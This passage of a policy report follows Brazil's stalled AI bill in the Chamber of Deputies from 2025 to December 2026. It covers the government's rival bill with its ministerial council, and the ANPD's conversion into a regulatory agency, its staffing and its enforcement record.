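The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025, and the committee had not voted by 5 December 2026. Senators had mostly argued about how much power the ANPD should have over other regulators. In the Chamber, there were more basic doubts about whether a senator's bill can give the ANPD this role and whether the agency could handle it on top of its new duties over social networks and children's safety online.

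### The hearings of 2025

The committee started work on 20 May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) gave Ribeiro until 25 November to write his report and left the rest of the year for the committee to debate and vote on it.

*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), produced for Data Privacy Brasil, covers twelve hearings up to 30 September. The first dealt only with the work plan. At the other eleven, 33.1% of the speakers came from companies, 27.7% from government and 21.6% from civil society, while 15% were researchers. The list omits an extraordinary hearing on 10 September, which appears in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Audiência Pública Extraordinária* (2025).

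The hearing on 6 August covered the governance of AI, including which public body should regulate it. More than half of the speakers came from government, and none came from universities.

At the hearings, speakers disagreed about whether to create a new AI regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel. Supporters of a new body feared that existing agencies would be overloaded and that their duties would overlap. Opponents thought that using existing agencies would be cheaper, more efficient and legally safer. Senator Marcos Pontes had said in 2024 that the Senate committee had immediately ruled out a dedicated AI agency, so the Chamber was reopening a question that senators had considered closed. Rodrigues and colleagues withheld the speakers' names, so their account does not show whether the ANPD made any of these arguments.

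Some speakers wanted separate rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. They compared a model to an engine and the finished product to a car. This distinction affects which agency would be the regulator. Anvisa can judge a diagnostic tool, but the model underneath it belongs to no particular industry, so the ANPD would probably regulate it under the Senate's text. A proposal on health would instead have the sector regulator write the technical rules, and hospitals could use AI only after formal proof that it works.

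### Missed dates

Ribeiro's November deadline passed without a report. He and Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, then agreed that the report would be due on 19 May 2026 and that the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. The Chamber missed both dates. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, an article by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

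On 9 June Hugo Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. He also said progress depended on talking to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This was sensible because the Senate will have the final say on any amendments the deputies make.

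Ribeiro's public remarks were largely about investment. In June he asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on incentives for data centres, but refused to add the incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). During the election campaign he argued that Brazil could not miss its opportunity in the new digital economy (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*). Supporting investment does not by itself imply a preference for one regulator over another. Some of the business press thought the bill would hurt companies. In May, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the Senate's text, if unchanged, could undermine the predictability it promised.

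By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, as reported in Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 December there was still no public sign of a report from Ribeiro, so the Senate's text remains the only version that either house has approved.

### Can a senator's bill give the ANPD new duties?

The AI bill may break the rule of reserved initiative because one senator filed it and another added the ANPD to it. If that rule covers a public body's duties as well as its creation, the chapter on the SIA is defective no matter how many legislators vote for it.

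The president could then veto the chapter, as Temer did in 2018 with the articles creating the ANPD. If the president signed it, a company fined under the new law could argue in court that the ANPD never had the power to fine it. In either case, Brazil might again have a law that sets out rights and duties without a secure authority to enforce them.

The government responded with its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which President Lula sent to Congress on 8 December 2025. CGI.br (2026), the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that helps govern the Brazilian internet, says the government did this to avoid a defect of initiative. The ministers are less direct in their memorandum, calling it "necessary and opportune" for the executive to propose how it should organise itself. Marques Junior (2025) reproduces the memorandum and the bill in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, written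 for the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB.

PL 6237/2025 would do little on its own. Almost all of its fourteen articles are about public bodies. It requires the ANPD to write rules on the impact assessments and incident reports required by "this law", but no article lays down a general duty to produce either. The bill makes sense only if Congress merges it with PL 2338/2023 or passes the two together. The house where a bill starts has the final say on it, which would be the Chamber for PL 6237/2025, because it came from the president, and the Senate for PL 2338/2023. That gives each house another reason to reach an agreement before voting.

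A simpler option was to let the president make the ANPD the AI authority by decree. Law 15.211 of 17 September 2025, known as the ECA Digital, protects children and adolescents online, and a presidential decree issued the same day made the ANPD the authority for it, according to the slides in Ortunho Junior (2025), *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*. Pacheco's original bill would have worked much the same way, since it left the choice of authority to the executive. But a later president could give the job to another body by a new decree.

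### A council of ministers above the agency

The government's bill keeps the ANPD as an AI authority, but puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) above it. The heads of up to five ministries would sit on the council with the head of the ANPD. It differs in several ways from Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024, which he and the full Senate revised before the Senate approved the bill on 10 December:

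| Subject | Gomes's draft | Government's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of the SIA | The ANPD coordinates the system | The CBIA sets policy, and the ANPD and sector regulators carry it out |
| General binding rules on disclosure, impact assessments and incidents | The ANPD writes them together with the other members | The ANPD writes them after a non-binding consultation |
| Audits of high-risk systems | The ANPD can audit in any industry | Sector regulators audit in their own fields, and the ANPD where there is no such regulator |
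| Areas without a regulator | The ANPD has full powers over economic activities | The ANPD has full powers over economic and social activities |
| International bodies | The ANPD represents Brazil | The ANPD takes part, with the Foreign Ministry coordinating |
| CRIA | A forum for cooperation between regulators | An advisory committee of business and civil society |

The ANPD would gain some power over the sector regulators because it could write the general rules without their agreement, but it would lose its right to audit systems in their industries. Its position relative to the government would clearly be weaker.

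The ANPD had not opposed a policy role for ministers. In 2023 Miriam Wimmer, one of its directors, wanted the executive to take charge of the national AI strategy. But the council's powers go further than strategy. Under Article 2 it would approve regulatory guidelines that the ANPD would have to implement, and it could require the agency to consider changes to the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 9 the regulators would follow the council's guidelines when deciding which companies' duties to relax or waive.

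The council also conflicts with the ANPD's request in May 2024 that no ministry be placed above the AI authority. If a ministry used AI to screen benefit applications, its minister might sit on the council whose guidelines the ANPD had to follow when it examined the software. The bill lets the ANPD question public bodies about their high-risk systems and issue recommendations, but this would not help much if the council's guidelines were the problem.

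There is a reasonable case for the council, though. AI policy includes jobs, industry and research, and the ANPD has no particular expertise in these areas. An elected government also has a better claim than a regulator to decide how to balance them. This would justify letting ministers set policy, but it is less clear why they should also guide decisions on exemptions, where an independent regulator is most useful.

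The bill would also help clarify who supervises a bank's hiring software, which the Senate's text leaves unclear. The ANPD would publish a list of high-risk uses naming the sector regulators responsible for each. The council could issue guidelines on how the sector regulators coordinate, but they would have no seats on it, and neither the council nor anyone else within the SIA could settle a dispute between two regulators.

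CGI.br welcomed both bills as collaborative and did not object to the council. But it spent much of its note arguing for its own place on the CRIA, so its approval is weak evidence that the government's design is better.

### A larger agency with more to do

While the AI bill was pending in Congress, Law 15.352 of 2026 made the ANPD a federal regulatory agency. The ANPD had already been calling itself an agency in December 2025. Victor Fernandes, the Justice Ministry's secretary for digital rights, said the law guaranteed the ANPD's independence and capacity, including its budget, according to the Senado Federal's verbatim transcript, *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026). At the same session, Fabricio da Mota Alves, who chairs Anatel's advisory council, said the ANPD now had its own career structure and permission to hold its first public examination for staff.

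These changes meet several of Ortunho's complaints from 2023. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, argue that the conversion expands the agency's enforcement capacity. According to Ortunho's slides, the staff grew from 218 in September 2025 to 412 in October 2026. But Queiroz reports that the new career posts had not yet been effectively filled, so the agency still depended on temporary and borrowed staff.

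The ANPD's duties also grew, through the ECA Digital and two 2026 decrees on the Marco Civil, Brazil's main internet law. One decree, on the protection of women online, requires platforms to prevent the mass circulation of crimes against women. Nearly doubling the staff in thirteen months was an improvement, but much of the added staff may have gone to these new tasks. The fear raised in the Chamber's hearings that AI would overload the agency therefore still seems justified.

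Some of the new work already involves AI. Fernandes told the Senate that early in 2026 the ANPD, the consumer protection secretariat and federal prosecutors took preventive action against a social network that was producing "nudified" images of women. The ANPD did not need the AI bill for this or for the Meta order of 2024.

### Cases and rules still open

In November 2026 the ANPD published an 85-page report on its first six years. Queiroz notes that the ANPD had opened 36 cases that could lead to penalties but had finished only eight by October.

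Of the 36 cases, 21 came from a single exercise in which the ANPD checked whether 56 companies and public bodies had named a data protection officer and offered people a way to make contact. Twenty-seven complied fully, eight received warnings and 21 faced penalty proceedings because they did not answer. That leaves 15 cases in six years about anything else, including data leaks and the misuse of sensitive information. Because the ANPD hopes to supervise AI across the economy, this small number is arguably more worrying than the share of cases still open, which depends partly on how recently they began.

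The ANPD defends itself by citing its "responsive" approach, which puts guidance and correction before punishment. The exercise partly supports this defence, since nearly half of the organisations fixed the problem without a penalty. The agency has also shown that it can impose a large penalty. In August 2026 it fined ByteDance Brasil, which controls TikTok, R$153.7 million over its handling of children's data and ordered the company to delete data it had collected improperly. Queiroz objects that a policy of correction needs figures on how many organisations actually changed their conduct.

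The ANPD had also closed only two of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, while 16 were under way and one had not started. The agenda mostly sets dates for starting work, so this is not quite as bad as it sounds. Some items had up to two years to begin, according to the agency's progress report on gov.br. But others had carried over from the previous agenda, and the ANPD was supposed to give those priority.

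One of the unfinished items is the use of AI under the LGPD. This delay is especially awkward because the ANPD has argued since 2023 that its experience with data protection prepares it for AI. Under either bill, it would also have to write general rules on impact assessments and serious incidents, which companies would need early.

### Ortunho's last year

In this period, Ortunho spoke more about the agency's new duties than about the AI bill. In December 2025 he said that the new law had expanded the ANPD's role in protecting minors online, according to MLex's *ANPD strengthened by new online child protection law, agency president says*.

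He did not mention AI or the bill in his speech to the Senate session of 10 August 2026. He called the ANPD the youngest of Brazil's regulatory agencies and said its staff, structure and budget were becoming better matched to the missions it had received since September 2025. Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur of the jurists' commission, told the session that she and others were working hard to get the bill through the Chamber. Alves, who also spoke, described AI governance as a task the agency would soon face and suggested that the ANPD might need a new name because it no longer dealt only with data protection.

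In September Ortunho told the magazine Veja that accusations of "superpowers" and censorship against the ANPD came from people opposed to its enforcement work. He repeated his earlier description of the ANPD as a body of the state. Rayssa Motta's interview (2026), *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*, was about social networks, not the AI bill. The accusations could still affect the bill, because the ANPD's residual role would probably give it authority over the AI those networks use. Senators had fought over AI on social networks in 2024, before the agency gained its new powers over platforms.

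Ortunho's six-year term ended in November 2026 with the bill still in committee. ANPD director Iagê Zendron Miola became interim president. On 12 November, he signed an order putting the agency's presidency in charge of a project with the United Nations Development Programme that pays for outside studies. Queiroz (2026) reports in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria* that the project includes five consultancies worth R$82,846.72 each, on subjects including AI.

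On 27 November Miola signed another order, allowing people from outside the civil service to apply to lead the unit that investigates data security incidents. Queiroz (2026) reported in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* that the pay was about half what private companies offer for similar work. Alves had told the Senate in August that the agency's next directors would need to know about AI governance as well as data protection. Miola was still interim president at the start of December.
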